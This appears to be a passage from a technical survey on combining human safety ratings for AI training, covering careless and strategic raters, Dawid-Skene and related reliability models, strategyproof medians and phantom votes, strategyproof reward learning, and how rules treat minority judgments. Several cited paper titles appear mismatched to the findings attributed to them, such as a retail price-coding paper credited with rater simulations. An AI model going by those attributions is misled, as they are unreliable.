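where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If 60% of the clicks favour A, perhaps everyone is attentive and opinion is split 60 to 40. Or perhaps everyone prefers A and only a fifth of the clicks are attentive. The data would look the same.

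Check items with known answers can separate these cases. A random click on a safe-or-unsafe question is wrong half the time, so if attentive raters never miss the check items, ε is twice the error rate on those items. If attentive raters sometimes miss them, this estimate is too high, which is a reason to use obvious items.

In DICES, quality checks removed 15% of the raters from the 350-conversation part and 8% from the other, which gives a rough idea of how common careless raters are. Both projects were closely managed, and the figures count only the careless raters that the checks could detect. The figures may be too low for an ordinary crowd-work platform, and they can't be applied to users who click on a comparison in the middle of a chat.

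AI-written answers are harder to count. A rater who pastes every item into a chatbot produces varied, plausible labels and can submit them at a believable pace, so the checks used for DICES would miss most of them. The random-click formula doesn't apply either, because a chatbot's errors are systematic. Oesterling and colleagues found that language models mostly agree with one another on safety items, so three raters who consult chatbots may add little more than one opinion to a panel. If that opinion is wrong about some kind of item, hiring more such raters makes the wrong label look better supported.

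### How many raters an item needs

The number of raters needed for a majority label depends almost entirely on how evenly people are split. The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen, attentive raters a panel needs for its majority to match the population's 95% of the time.

| Share of the population in the minority | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7 |
| 36% | 35 |
| 45% | 270 |
| 49% | 6,800 |

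Random clicking raises the number of raters needed, because it narrows the margin between the two sides. When 20% of clicks are random, the margin shrinks to 80% of its size, so a close item needs about 1.6 times as many raters. The usual three to five raters are generally enough only for lopsided items. Hiring thousands to settle a 51–49 split makes little sense, though, because the useful finding is that people are split.

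The number of raters needed to record the split itself is more predictable. Estimating a share of 0.36 for one item to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 90 raters, and halving the margin to 0.05 takes about 360. The DICES studies mentioned earlier, which had other purposes, arrived at 20 to 100 raters per item.

A developer who can't get more raters can try to make better use of the existing ones by estimating how reliable each one is. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated items with three, five or seven votes each. A method that estimates each rater's pattern of errors recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote did. This advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when no rater was adversarial, and grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters missed positive cases more often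 than they raised false alarms, as tired safety raters are likely to do.

A simpler method, which gave each rater a single weight for overall accuracy, barely improved on majority vote and matched it exactly with three votes. This makes sense because one dissenter can outvote two others only if the dissenter's weight is greater than their combined weight.

### Dawid–Skene, step by step

The method that did best in the simulation dates from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true answer. It breaks the circle, in which knowing the right labels requires knowing the good raters and the reverse, by guessing one and improving both in turn. For safety flags it works like this:

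1. Start with a guess at the probability that each item is unsafe, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate each rater's errors. An item with a probability of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of an unsafe item and 0.4 of a safe one. If the items Ana rated add up to 30 unsafe items in this way, and those she flagged account for 27 of the 30, her detection rate is 90%. Her false-alarm rate comes from the safe portions. The average of all the probabilities estimates how common unsafe items are.
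3. Recalculate each item's probability from the raters' estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If π<sub>*k*</sub> is the overall frequency of category *k*, and θ<sub>*r*</sub>(*s* | *k*) is the chance that rater *r* answers *s* when the truth is *k*, then

$$P(\text{truth is } k \mid \text{ratings}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_r \theta_r(s_r \mid k)$$

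Suppose that 30% of items are unsafe. Ana detects 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, while Ben and Cal each detect 60% and wrongly flag 10%. Ana flags an item and the other two don't. The odds that it is unsafe are

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.9}{0.05}\times\frac{0.4}{0.9}\times\frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 1.52$$

which is a probability of 60%. Majority vote would have called the item safe.

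*BayesPath* (2026), which applies the method to an AI system that reads tissue slides, points out that votes alone determine the error rates only up to a swap of the categories. A solution in which most raters are good fits the flags exactly as well as one in which "safe" and "unsafe" are swapped and most raters are terrible. Starting from the vote shares normally leads to the sensible solution, because it presumes that most raters are right more often than not. Starting from some known labels is more reliable. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to start the procedure for two language models acting as raters. With enough known labels, a developer can count each rater's errors directly instead of inferring them from the votes. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*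 (2026) describes Dawid–Skene as an approximation to this direct count for when the true labels are unavailable.

The method also needs enough ratings from each person. Describing a rater's behaviour takes two numbers for safe-or-unsafe flags but twenty for a five-point scale, four for each true score. Thirty rated items are far too few to estimate those twenty numbers.

### The assumption of one true answer

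Dawid–Skene assumes that every item has one correct label and that, given this label, raters err independently. Raters who consult similar chatbots do not err independently, and neither do the two language models in the GitHub study if they learned from similar data. The method then counts a shared mistake as several separate pieces of evidence.

Assuming that each item has one correct label is the bigger problem for safety ratings. Take a response that 36% of people sincerely find harmful, and suppose the model assumes that 30% of items are harmful and every rater errs 30% of the time. With four flags out of eleven, the estimated probability of harm is about 3%, as calculated earlier. With 40 flags out of 110, it is less than one in a billion. The share of people who object is the same, but the output measures confidence in a single answer, which approaches certainty as raters are added.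 A group that consistently dissents can also get high estimated error rates and lose its influence on other items.

Later methods keep the assumption and change the description of the raters. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compares several of them. MACE assumes that a rater either gives the true label or produces noise, which makes it suitable for catching spammers. GLAD allows for difficult items. Its probability that rater *m* labels item *i* correctly is

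$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i}}$$

where α measures the rater's ability and β how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, and 55% of the time when it is 0.1. A negative ability describes someone who is usually wrong, perhaps after reading the scale backwards. GLAD can thus attribute disagreement to a confusing item instead of blaming the raters, which is fairer to them, but it still treats the disagreement as a failure to find the answer.

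### Reliability in reward-model training

The same idea works for pairwise comparisons, even if no two raters see the same pair. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value α<sub>*k*</sub> for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model, so that rater *k* prefers response *i* to response *j* with probability

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r_i - r_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts the rewards and the trust values together. A rater's trust value rises if their choices agree with the current rewards and moves towards zero if they click at random. A rater who consistently chooses the worse option gets a negative value, which turns those choices into useful evidence.

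In this model too, reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but a language model or robot trained on the reversed rewards would learn to do the opposite of what was wanted. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting all rewards at zero and all raters with equal trust, so that the majority sets the initial direction. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one adversarial one, training found the right direction every time. It never did with one reliable rater and three adversarial ones. When rewards started at large random values, training succeeded in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, and in 18% when the fourth rater was random. All the raters were simulated, and the full training experiments were on robot-control tasks, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how well it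 would work with human raters.

Cai and Li look for inattentive users of a chatbot by showing them responses from two models of different quality. Attentive users should usually prefer the better model's responses, while random clickers choose each model's about half the time. If attentive users choose the better model 74% of the time, a random clicker is about 245 times as likely as an attentive user to choose it in exactly 26 of 50 comparisons.

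They tested this with 400 simulated users, who each made 50 comparisons, and trained a language model on the choices of the 80% who seemed most attentive. On one set of prompts, where a fifth of the users were mostly clicking at random, the trained model's win rate against the original was 63% without filtering and 67% with it. Gains in the other main tests ranged from one to six points. Filtering didn't help when both responses came from the same model, because attentive users then had no reason to favour either source. In a safety project, the raters would have to consider the "better" model better. If it is more capable but less cautious, a careful rater who often prefers the cautious answer could look inattentive.

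### Capping each rater's influence

Reliability methods need a record for each rater, and majority vote needs several raters per item. Some items have neither. If only one person has rated an item, its mean and median are both that person's rating. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) argue that when an item has few raters, the honest ones may be outnumbered or absent, so no rule can ignore the bad ones. They instead limit how far any one rater can move a score.

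Their quadratically regularised median adds a penalty for leaving a default score *d*. It returns the *z* that minimises

$$\frac{(z-d)^2}{2L} + \sum_i |z - s_i|$$

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The penalty's slope rises by 1/*L* for each point that *z* moves, while one rater's term has a slope of at most 1 in either direction. Removing a rater can therefore move the minimum by at most *L*. Between two neighbouring scores, the solution is simply

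$$z = d + L\,(\text{raters above } z - \text{raters below } z)$$

With a default of 3 and *L* = 0.5, a single 5 gives a label of 3.5, two give 4, and four are needed to reach 5. The eleven-rater example still gets a 2, the same as its median. Changing one, two and three of its 1s to 5s gives 2.5, 3 and 3.5, whereas the ordinary median goes to 2, 3 and 5. The cap also reduces the jump in the label on polarised items. When two of 100 raters switch sides in the 51–49 split, the label moves from 2 to 4 instead of from 1 to 5, and with *L* = 0.1 it moves only from 2.8 to 3.2.

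Allouah and colleagues also cap the mean by pulling distant scores towards a regularised median before averaging. The permitted distance from that median grows with the number of raters, so with enough raters the rule returns the ordinary mean. On a 1-to-5 scale with a default of 3 and *L* = 0.5, 32 raters are enough.

Sparse ratings are a separate problem because one item may have drawn the harsh raters and another the lenient ones. The full voting method, Mehestan, first puts raters on a common scale by comparing pairs of raters on the items both have rated. In tests with 150 simulated voters and 300 items, setting *L* to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and helped considerably when some voters were malicious. When ratings were very sparse, a simpler method that rescaled each voter's scores separately and took medians did better, because few voters had rated the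 same items.

A smaller *L* gives more protection but requires more raters before the label reflects what they think. With *L* = 0.1, the eleven-rater example gets 2.7 instead of 2 because the default still affects the label. The default matters most for items with few ratings, and choosing it is a safety decision. If a developer sets it to 1, so that items count as harmless until raters object, an item whose only rating is a sincere 5 gets a label of 1.5 when *L* is 0.5.

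## Strategic raters

A strategic rater reads the item, forms a view of it, and submits whichever rating will bring the training target closest to that view. Unlike a careless rater's errors, this choice depends on the aggregation rule, so a developer can sometimes remove the reason to lie by changing the rule.

In the eleven-rater example, one rater honestly scores the response 3. If the developer averages the scores, the label is 2.55, which this rater thinks is too low. Reporting a 5 instead raises the mean to 2.73 but leaves the median at 2. Dropping the highest and lowest scores before averaging, as sports juries often do, doesn't help. The lie then raises the label from 2.44 to 2.67, a slightly larger gain than under the plain mean.

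The other raters can exaggerate too. A rater whose honest score is 2 can pull the mean closer to 2 by reporting 1, because the mean is above 2. If all eleven keep adjusting their reports until nobody can gain by changing theirs, the seven who want a label of 2 or less all report 1, and the four who want 3 or more all report 5. The mean settles at 27/11, or about 2.45, so the label has hardly moved. But every score is now either 1 or 5, so the scores no longer record how severe each rater thinks the harm is.

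### Why honesty pays under the median

The proof that the median is strategyproof applies to raters with single-peaked preferences. Each such rater has one favourite label, the peak, and likes other labels less the further they lie from it on either side. If a rater wants the label to match their own judgment, the peak is their honest score.

Let *M* be the median of an odd number of scores, and suppose a rater's honest score is below *M*. Changing it to any other score up to *M* leaves the median unchanged. Reporting a score above *M* either leaves the median unchanged or raises it, moving it further from what the rater wants. The same argument applies in reverse to a rater whose honest score is above *M*, and a rater whose honest score equals *M* already has the ideal label. This holds whatever the other raters report, so no rater needs to guess the others' scores.

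The members of a group can't all gain by misreporting their scores together either. To raise the median above *M*, at least one member has to switch from a score of *M* or less to a score above *M*. That member wanted a label no higher than *M*, so they end up worse off. The same is true of lowering the median.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that with an even number of raters, the usual practice of averaging the two middle scores again lets a rater pull the label toward their own view by misreporting. If two raters' honest scores for a response are 2 and 4, the label is 3, but the first rater can lower it to 2.5 by reporting a 1. Always using the lower middle score, or always the higher, prevents this.

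The proof doesn't cover a campaigner who thinks a response deserves a 3 but wants it labelled 5. That rater will report a 5 even under the median. Strategyproof rules differ greatly in how easily this lie changes the label. The maximum is strategyproof because a rater who wants a 3 can't lower someone else's 5, and gets a 3 by reporting it if everyone else scores lower. But a single campaigner can set the maximum to 5.

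### Phantom votes

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which other rules share the median's property. Suppose that preferences are single-peaked, each of *n* raters reports one score, and the rule treats all raters alike. Then every strategyproof rule takes the median of the *n* scores together with *n* + 1 fixed numbers, which theorists call phantom votes. If the rule must also return any score on which all the raters agree, two of the phantoms sit at opposite ends of the scale and cancel out. That leaves ten phantoms for eleven raters:

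| Position of the ten phantoms | Resulting rule | Label in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 1, five at 5 | Median | 2 |
| Two at 1, eight at 5 | 80% quantile | 5 |
| All at 5 | Maximum | 5 |
| All at 3 | 3, unless every score lies on the same side of 3 | 3 |
| Evenly spaced between 1 and 5 | Uniform median | 2.45 |

The *k*th phantom is the label that the rule gives when *k* raters report 5 and the rest report 1. A developer can fully specify a strategyproof rule by choosing a label for each such split, as long as the label never falls as *k* rises. The ordinary median gives a label of 1 when up to five raters report 5, and a label of 5 when six or more do. The quadratically regularised median, which limits each rater's influence, also belongs to this family, and its phantoms are spaced evenly around the default score.

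The uniform median gives 2.45, the same label the mean gave once every rater was reporting strategically. These two labels always match, because each evenly spaced phantom is the mean of a panel in which *k* raters report 5 and the others report 1. A developer who prefers the mean but expects strategic raters can therefore use the uniform median to get the same label from honest scores, and keep those scores for other uses.

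### The case for median grades

Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, argue that juries and voters should grade each candidate in a shared vocabulary, such as "excellent" to "mediocre", and that the median should be the final grade, a method they call majority judgment. They also require the final grade to rise whenever every rater gives a higher grade. This excludes phantoms strictly inside the scale, and the only strategyproof rules left are those that return a score of fixed rank, such as the median, the maximum or the third-highest.

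To choose among these rules, Balinski and Laraki count the raters who could push the result in the direction they want, whatever their reason, so the count includes campaigners. With the mean of the eleven scores, eight raters could raise the label and seven could lower it. No single rater could move the median either way. Other sets of scores can make the median easier to move, but at most six of eleven raters can push it in a given direction. All eleven can push the mean in the worst case, and all eleven can sometimes raise the maximum. They prove that the median has the lowest worst-case count of any rule they allow.

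Medians on a five-point scale often tie, and majority judgment breaks ties by removing the median score from each item and comparing again. When an even number of scores is left, it uses the worse of the two middle ones. The eleven-rater example and a response that all eleven raters scored 2 both have a median of 2, and the next two comparisons also give 2 for each. In the fourth comparison, the example's middle scores are 1 and 3, so it gets a 3 and ranks as more harmful.

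Rankings are harder than labels to protect from strategic raters. If a developer generates several responses and keeps the safest, a rater may care less about each label than about which response wins. Balinski and Laraki prove that no grading rule of the type they consider is strategyproof when raters care about the winner. Fixed-rank rules, such as the median, give partial protection. Suppose response A has a median harm score of 2 and B has 3, but one rater thinks A is worse. This rater can lower B's median only if their honest score for B is at least 3. Their honest score for A is then above 3, which already exceeds A's median, so increasing it can't raise that median. Similarly, if the rater can raise A's median, they can't lower B's, so they can shift at most one of the two in their favor.

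In most safety projects, each rater sees only some of the items. Laraki and Varloot (2023) study this case in *Grading and ranking a large number of candidates* and prove that under a strategyproof rule, a rater's score for one item can't affect the label of another item that the same rater scored. This rules out weighting raters by their track record, as the Dawid–Skene method does. With such weighting, a rater could agree with the panel on hundreds of items they don't care about, earn a high estimated reliability, and then use the extra weight to shift the label of the one item they do care about. Reliability weighting protects against careless raters but can be exploited by strategic ones, so a developer has to judge which are more common.

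Laraki and Varloot do allow a rule to predict a score for each rater who didn't see an item, which can correct for an unusually harsh or lenient panel. But the predictions come from the scores those raters gave to other items, so raters gain some influence over items they never saw. The definition of strategyproofness used here ignores that influence.

### Distributions and thresholds

A developer may want the whole spread of opinion instead of one label, and may let raters express doubt by dividing their probability among several scores. If the developer averages these distributions, a rater can shift the result by exaggerating. Suppose three raters put the chance that a response is unsafe at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The average is 0.3, but the third rater can raise it to 0.43 by claiming to be certain that the response is unsafe.

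Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, look for rules that prevent raters from gaining by misreporting when the outcomes have an order, as harm scores do. They consider the probability that the score is at or below each threshold. A rule is level-strategyproof if no rater can bring the combined probability at any threshold closer to their own by misreporting. This suits decisions that depend on the chance of crossing a threshold, such as whether to evacuate the area around a volcano, even if nobody knows in advance what the threshold will be.

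The rule they favour, the proportional-cumulative, applies the uniform median at each threshold. If *F<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is rater *i*'s probability that the score is at most *a*, the combined probability is

$$F(a) = \text{median}\left(F_1(a), \ldots, F_n(a), \tfrac{1}{n}, \tfrac{2}{n}, \ldots, \tfrac{n-1}{n}\right)$$

For the three raters above, the combined chance that the response is unsafe is one third, and it remains one third if the third rater claims certainty.

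The rule can give zero probability to a score that every rater thinks possible. Suppose one of two raters gives a 60% chance of a score of 2 or less and an 80% chance of 3 or less, while the other gives 10% and 40%. The only phantom is at 50%, which is the median at both thresholds, so the combined probability of a score of exactly 3 is zero, although the raters put it at 20% and 30%. Laraki and Varloot accept this because their rule is meant for decisions about thresholds, where the problem doesn't arise.

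When each rater gives a single score, every *F<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is 0 or 1. If *k* of the *n* raters score the item at or below *a*, the formula returns *k*/*n*, so the resulting distribution is the histogram of the scores. Laraki and Varloot prove that the proportional-cumulative is the only level-strategyproof rule with this property.

The rater who honestly scores the example response 3 therefore has nothing to gain at any threshold by reporting a 5:

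| Threshold | This rater's own probability | Combined, honest report | Combined, after reporting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 4/11 | 4/11 |
| 2 or less | 0 | 7/11 | 7/11 |
| 3 or less | 1 | 8/11 | 7/11 |
| 4 or less | 1 | 8/11 | 7/11 |

The lie changes nothing at the first two thresholds and makes the last two worse from the rater's own point of view.

But the incentive to lie returns if training later reduces the histogram to its mean. On a 1-to-5 scale, the mean is 5 minus the sum of the four combined shares. The lie lowers that sum from 27/11 to 25/11, so the mean rises from 2.55 to 2.73, the same change as when the developer averaged the scores directly. The rater accepts distorting the last two shares because this offsets a share at the second threshold that they think is far too high. A developer who trains a model to predict the full histogram and then uses the expected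 harm score as a reward therefore creates the same incentive. Blocking a response whenever the share of scores at 3 or above passes a fixed cutoff does not, because that is a fixed-rank rule.

### Several features at once

Many targets consist of several numbers. Raters might score a response separately for violence and for bias, or a developer might estimate how much weight each rater gives to a dozen features of a reply. One natural extension of the median takes the median of each number separately. This remains strategyproof for raters who want the result close to their own scores, because misreporting a score can only leave that median unchanged or move it further from the rater's true score.

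Another extension is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reported points. Engineers like it because a minority of malicious participants can't move it arbitrarily far. It is where a point would settle if each rater pulled it toward their own report with equal force.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a simple case in which a rater gains by lying. With three raters, the pulls balance only if they are 120° apart. Suppose one rater is so far to the right that their pull always points right. As a strategic rater changes their report, the result then moves along a straight line that starts at the remaining rater. If the strategic rater is honest, the result stops where the direction to their true target makes a 60° angle with that line. A suitable lie moves the result to the point on the line closest to the target, where the angle is 90°. The honest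 result is about 1.15 times as far from the target as that point.

The gain can be much larger. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it has no upper limit if the other raters disagree strongly about one issue and hardly at all about the rest, so that their opinions lie nearly along a line. This also requires the strategic rater's target to be in a very particular place. If many raters' opinions are drawn independently from a smooth distribution, the possible gain is very likely to stay below a limit that depends on the distribution.

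Their worry that lying will encourage more lying seems more serious. In the bad cases, a rater's best lie is to report a position closer to the line of main disagreement. If everyone does this, the reported opinions look even more one-dimensional, which increases the reward for lying again. Raters could end up reporting views only on the most polarised issue. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest rescaling the dimensions before taking the median, so that raters' pulls along the polarised dimension count for less.

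### One rater against a reward model

Raters may care only about what the chatbot does, not about the estimated weights. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of *k* raters judges *n* pairs of responses and has a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The developer uses the answers to choose a policy (a way of responding to prompts). Each rater wants the policy that scores best on their true weights, and a strategic rater can answer as if their weights were different.

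Two published methods for learning from diverse raters fail this test. One maximises a cautious estimate of average welfare, and the other maximises the welfare of the worst-off rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under the first method, a single strategic rater can eliminate almost all the achievable welfare. In their example, one rater disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody.

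Suppose ten of eleven raters value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, and the eleventh values them the other way around. B uses bullet points, which none of the raters care about. If the eleventh rater always picks the reply with bullet points, the developer may conclude that bullet points are worth 20 to this rater. The estimated total is then 21 for B and 10 for A, so the chatbot learns to give B, and average welfare falls from 10/11 to 1/11.

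Strict strategyproofness can also lead to a much worse policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* raters can do *k* times worse than the best policy, even with unlimited data. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can choose poor replies. For example, eleven raters might each have a different favourite reply, worth 1 to that rater and 0 to the others, while a twelfth reply is worth 0.99 to everybody. Following any one rater then gives an average value of 0.09 instead of 0.99. A rule limited to two fixed replies also does badly if both of them are bad.

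### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by restricting which policies are possible. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons, which gives an estimate of that rater's weights.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that the data can't rule out.
3. Take the median of each weight across raters, for every combination of weights in these sets.
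4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of the resulting medians.

The key assumption is that the achievable policies form a box, meaning the developer can set the average level of each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. If the estimates are exact, the best policy then sets each feature to its maximum when the median weight is positive and to its minimum when it is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature between "more" and "less", so a rater who lies can only help the other side. In the bullet-point example, ten of the eleven raters give that feature a weight of zero, so the median is zero and the lie has no effect.

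The argument fails when features trade off against each other, as real features often do. Suppose three raters weight helpfulness and safety at (1, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 1), so the medians are (1, 1). If the developer can maximise both features, all three raters get what they want. Now suppose the squares of the two levels must add up to 1, so more of one means less of the other. The best policy for the medians gives both equal levels, but the third rater wants twice as much helpfulness as safety. By reporting weights of (2, 0.5), this rater changes the medians to (1, 0.5) and gets exactly that ratio. In safety work, the detail that makes an answer useful can also make it dangerous, so it looks like a strong assumption that the two levels can be set independently.

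Estimation errors leave some incentive to lie even inside the box. With *d* features, the most a rater can gain is of the order of

$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many comparisons per rater halve this limit. The factor κ is smaller when a rater's comparisons cover the full range of possible policies. Ordinary guarantees only need data about the best policy, but a liar might steer training towards any of them.

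If raters are honest, the welfare loss is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{d/n}$$

where κ\* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of raters, so keeping it constant while doubling the panel takes four times as many comparisons from each person. The first term shrinks as the panel grows because the median of the raters' weights is supposed to settle near their mean. That is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average. But if 19% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 81% give it −0.1, the mean is positive and the median stays negative however many raters the developer hires. The algorithm would minimise a feature that raises average welfare.

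### Voting choice by choice

A paper from August 2026 reaches a more optimistic result by a different route. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set estimation aside and suppose that the developer receives each rater's weights directly. The deployed model faces a stream of choices between two responses. For choice *z*, let α<sub>*z*</sub> be the difference between the two responses' features and *q<sub>z</sub>* the chance that the model picks the first. The model's impact is the average

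$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha_z\left(q_z - \tfrac12\right)\right]$$

and a rater with weights θ gets a welfare of θ · ψ, compared with choosing at random.

Since this is a sum over choices, each rater wants their preferred response to win every time. No rater gains by lying if the developer settles each choice by a vote that uses only the direction of each rater's preference, and extra support for a response never hurts it. Majority vote meets these conditions, as does a random dictatorship, which answers each choice as a randomly drawn rater would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the average welfare of that lottery, or come as close as the developer likes, so the developer need not keep a separate model for every rater.

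Both papers avoid the impossibility result by splitting one large decision into small votes, and both assume that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features. Kleine Buening and colleagues use votes over features. Their method allows for noisy comparisons and limited data, but it needs the box and achieves only approximate honesty. Wojtowicz and colleagues use votes over choices and achieve exact honesty without the box, but they don't account for estimation errors.

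Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary training on pooled comparisons is strategyproof if raters always choose the response they prefer and the training pairs have the same mix as the choices in deployment. This differs from Kleine Buening and colleagues' finding that existing methods are easy to manipulate, partly because they studied methods that estimate how strongly each rater feels, which a rater can exaggerate. With pooled labels and perfectly consistent raters, each rater has only one vote per comparison.

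The bigger difference is in what the model does after training. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, it chooses between two given responses, whereas a chatbot trained to maximise reward writes whatever scores highest. A reward model trained on raw comparisons ranks responses by Borda's rule. In the medicine example, where three raters prefer the full answer to the careful one and the careful one to a refusal, the careful answer won with a Borda score of 0.7. If two of the three pretend to prefer the refusal to the careful answer, its score drops to 0.5 and the full answer wins with 0.6. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, this lie hurts the raters who tell it, because the model sometimes has to choose between the careful answer and the refusal, and will now refuse more often. A chatbot that always writes the full answer never faces that choice, so the lie does them no harm. The guarantee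 for pooled training therefore shouldn't reassure a developer who trains hard towards the highest reward.

Random dictatorship can also reduce welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its distortion has no limit, and the worst cases again involve a minority with strong preferences and a majority that mildly opposes them. They didn't find that pattern in four datasets of human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, and the welfare loss in those datasets was limited. The chatbot dataset recorded 2,387 people's general preferences about replies, not safety ratings.

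### Paying for honesty

Payments can make honesty worthwhile under rules that would otherwise reward lying. One approach charges each rater for the loss their report causes others. Suppose three people value a refusal over an answer at $3, −$1 and −$1. The total is positive, so the chatbot refuses. The first person's report changed the outcome and cost the others $2, so the first person pays $2 and still comes out $1 ahead. If the second person claims −$4 to get an answer, they gain $1 but pay $2, the net loss to the other two.

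Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several adaptations of this idea to language-model training but consider payments impractical in many applications. Payments are particularly awkward in safety rating because the raters are workers who expect to receive money rather than pay it, and they are usually judging harm to other people, which has no obvious price to them.

Scoring rules charge no one and instead pay raters according to how well their stated probabilities match what happens later. Suppose the payment is 1 − (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the chance is 0.7 then expects 0.79 for reporting 0.7 and 0.70 for reporting 1. But someone has to observe the outcome, which Laraki and Varloot note isn't possible when the event is far in the future or a wrong decision may be catastrophic. For example,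 a developer can't release instructions for a weapon to find out which rater was right.

Researchers also train neural networks to set payments, penalizing the network during training for any gain a rater could make by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that a weak search for profitable lies can make it seem that raters can't gain by lying when they can.

### How much strategic rating is there?

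These papers show what a strategic rater could do, but they contain much less about how often safety raters do it. Kleine Buening and colleagues motivate their model with the possibility that raters misreport to promote their own views. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the choices in their datasets as sincere.

The concrete cases of strategic rating come from other fields. Balinski and Laraki cite a judge who tried to manipulate the pairs figure skating at the 2002 Olympics. They also discuss wine judges, whose official form asks for points on 14 attributes and uses the sum to determine the medal. They report strong evidence that judges tend to decide on the medal first and then fill in points that add up to it. Raters in DICES, whose overall verdict came from their answers to a list of detailed questions, could have done the same. That wouldn't necessarily be dishonest, but it would make the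 detailed answers less informative than they look.

The closest case in AI safety is Adversarial Nibbler, whose contestants had a reason to exaggerate but may have been sincere. Incentives probably vary a lot with the source of the ratings. A paid worker who scores hundreds of unrelated responses has little reason to care about any one label. Users who rate a chatbot's political answers, or companies whose products it discusses, have much more reason to care. Paid workers also want to keep their jobs, and if they think the developer removes people who disagree with the majority, they do best to report what they expect others to say. Raters then appear to agree more than they do, and taking the median doesn't prevent this, because these raters aren't trying to influence the label.

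A developer could test for exaggeration by telling a random half of the raters that the label will be the mean of their scores and the other half that it will be the median. Honest raters should score the same way in both groups, while strategic raters should give more 1s and 5s when they expect a mean.

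## What happens to minority judgments

The defences against careless and strategic raters limit how much a few people can change a label, and they limit sincere raters in the same way. The table shows the label when a like-minded block of raters all score an item 5 and everyone else on the panel scores it 1.

| Rule | Block of 10% | Block of 30% | Block of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 | 5 |
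| Binary majority | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Mean | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Soft label (share unsafe) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 80% quantile | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Veto | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

Under the median or a majority vote, the block has no influence until its share *s* exceeds one half. Under the mean or a soft label, its influence is proportional to *s*, and the mean is 1 + 4*s*. Under a quantile label at level α, the block has no influence until *s* exceeds 1 − α, and then it fully determines the label. Under a veto, a single member of the block can determine the label.

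In the eleven-rater example, three of the raters (27%) gave a 5. If they had given a 2 instead, the median would still be 2, but the mean would fall from 2.55 to 1.73.

Later steps can remove the minority's proportional influence. If a developer calls an item unsafe when its mean reaches 3, the dissenting raters again need to make up half the panel to change the outcome. If a developer instead blocks a response when the soft label exceeds 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is how many times worse a missed harm is than a false alarm, the dissenting raters decide the outcome once their share exceeds that threshold. With *c* = 3, they need to be just over a quarter of the panel.

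A minority can still win a majority vote when the other raters are divided. If 30% of raters flag an item, they need only 29% of the others to agree. If none of the others see the problem, the majority label discards the minority's judgment entirely, even though this is when that judgment adds the most information.

### Who is on the panel

These figures assume that the panel mirrors the population, which a small panel rarely does. The table shows how often a group that makes up 20% of the population is missing from a random panel, and how often it holds a majority.

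| Panel size | Group absent | Group holds a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 6% |
| 11 | 9% | 1% |

Suppose that everyone in this group, 20% of the population, objects to a certain kind of response and nobody else does. With three raters per item, majority vote labels 10% of such responses unsafe, and a one-rater veto labels 49% unsafe. With eleven raters, the figures are 1% and 91%. Adding raters therefore moves both rates further from 20%. Soft labels average 20% whatever the panel size, although any single item's label may be far off.

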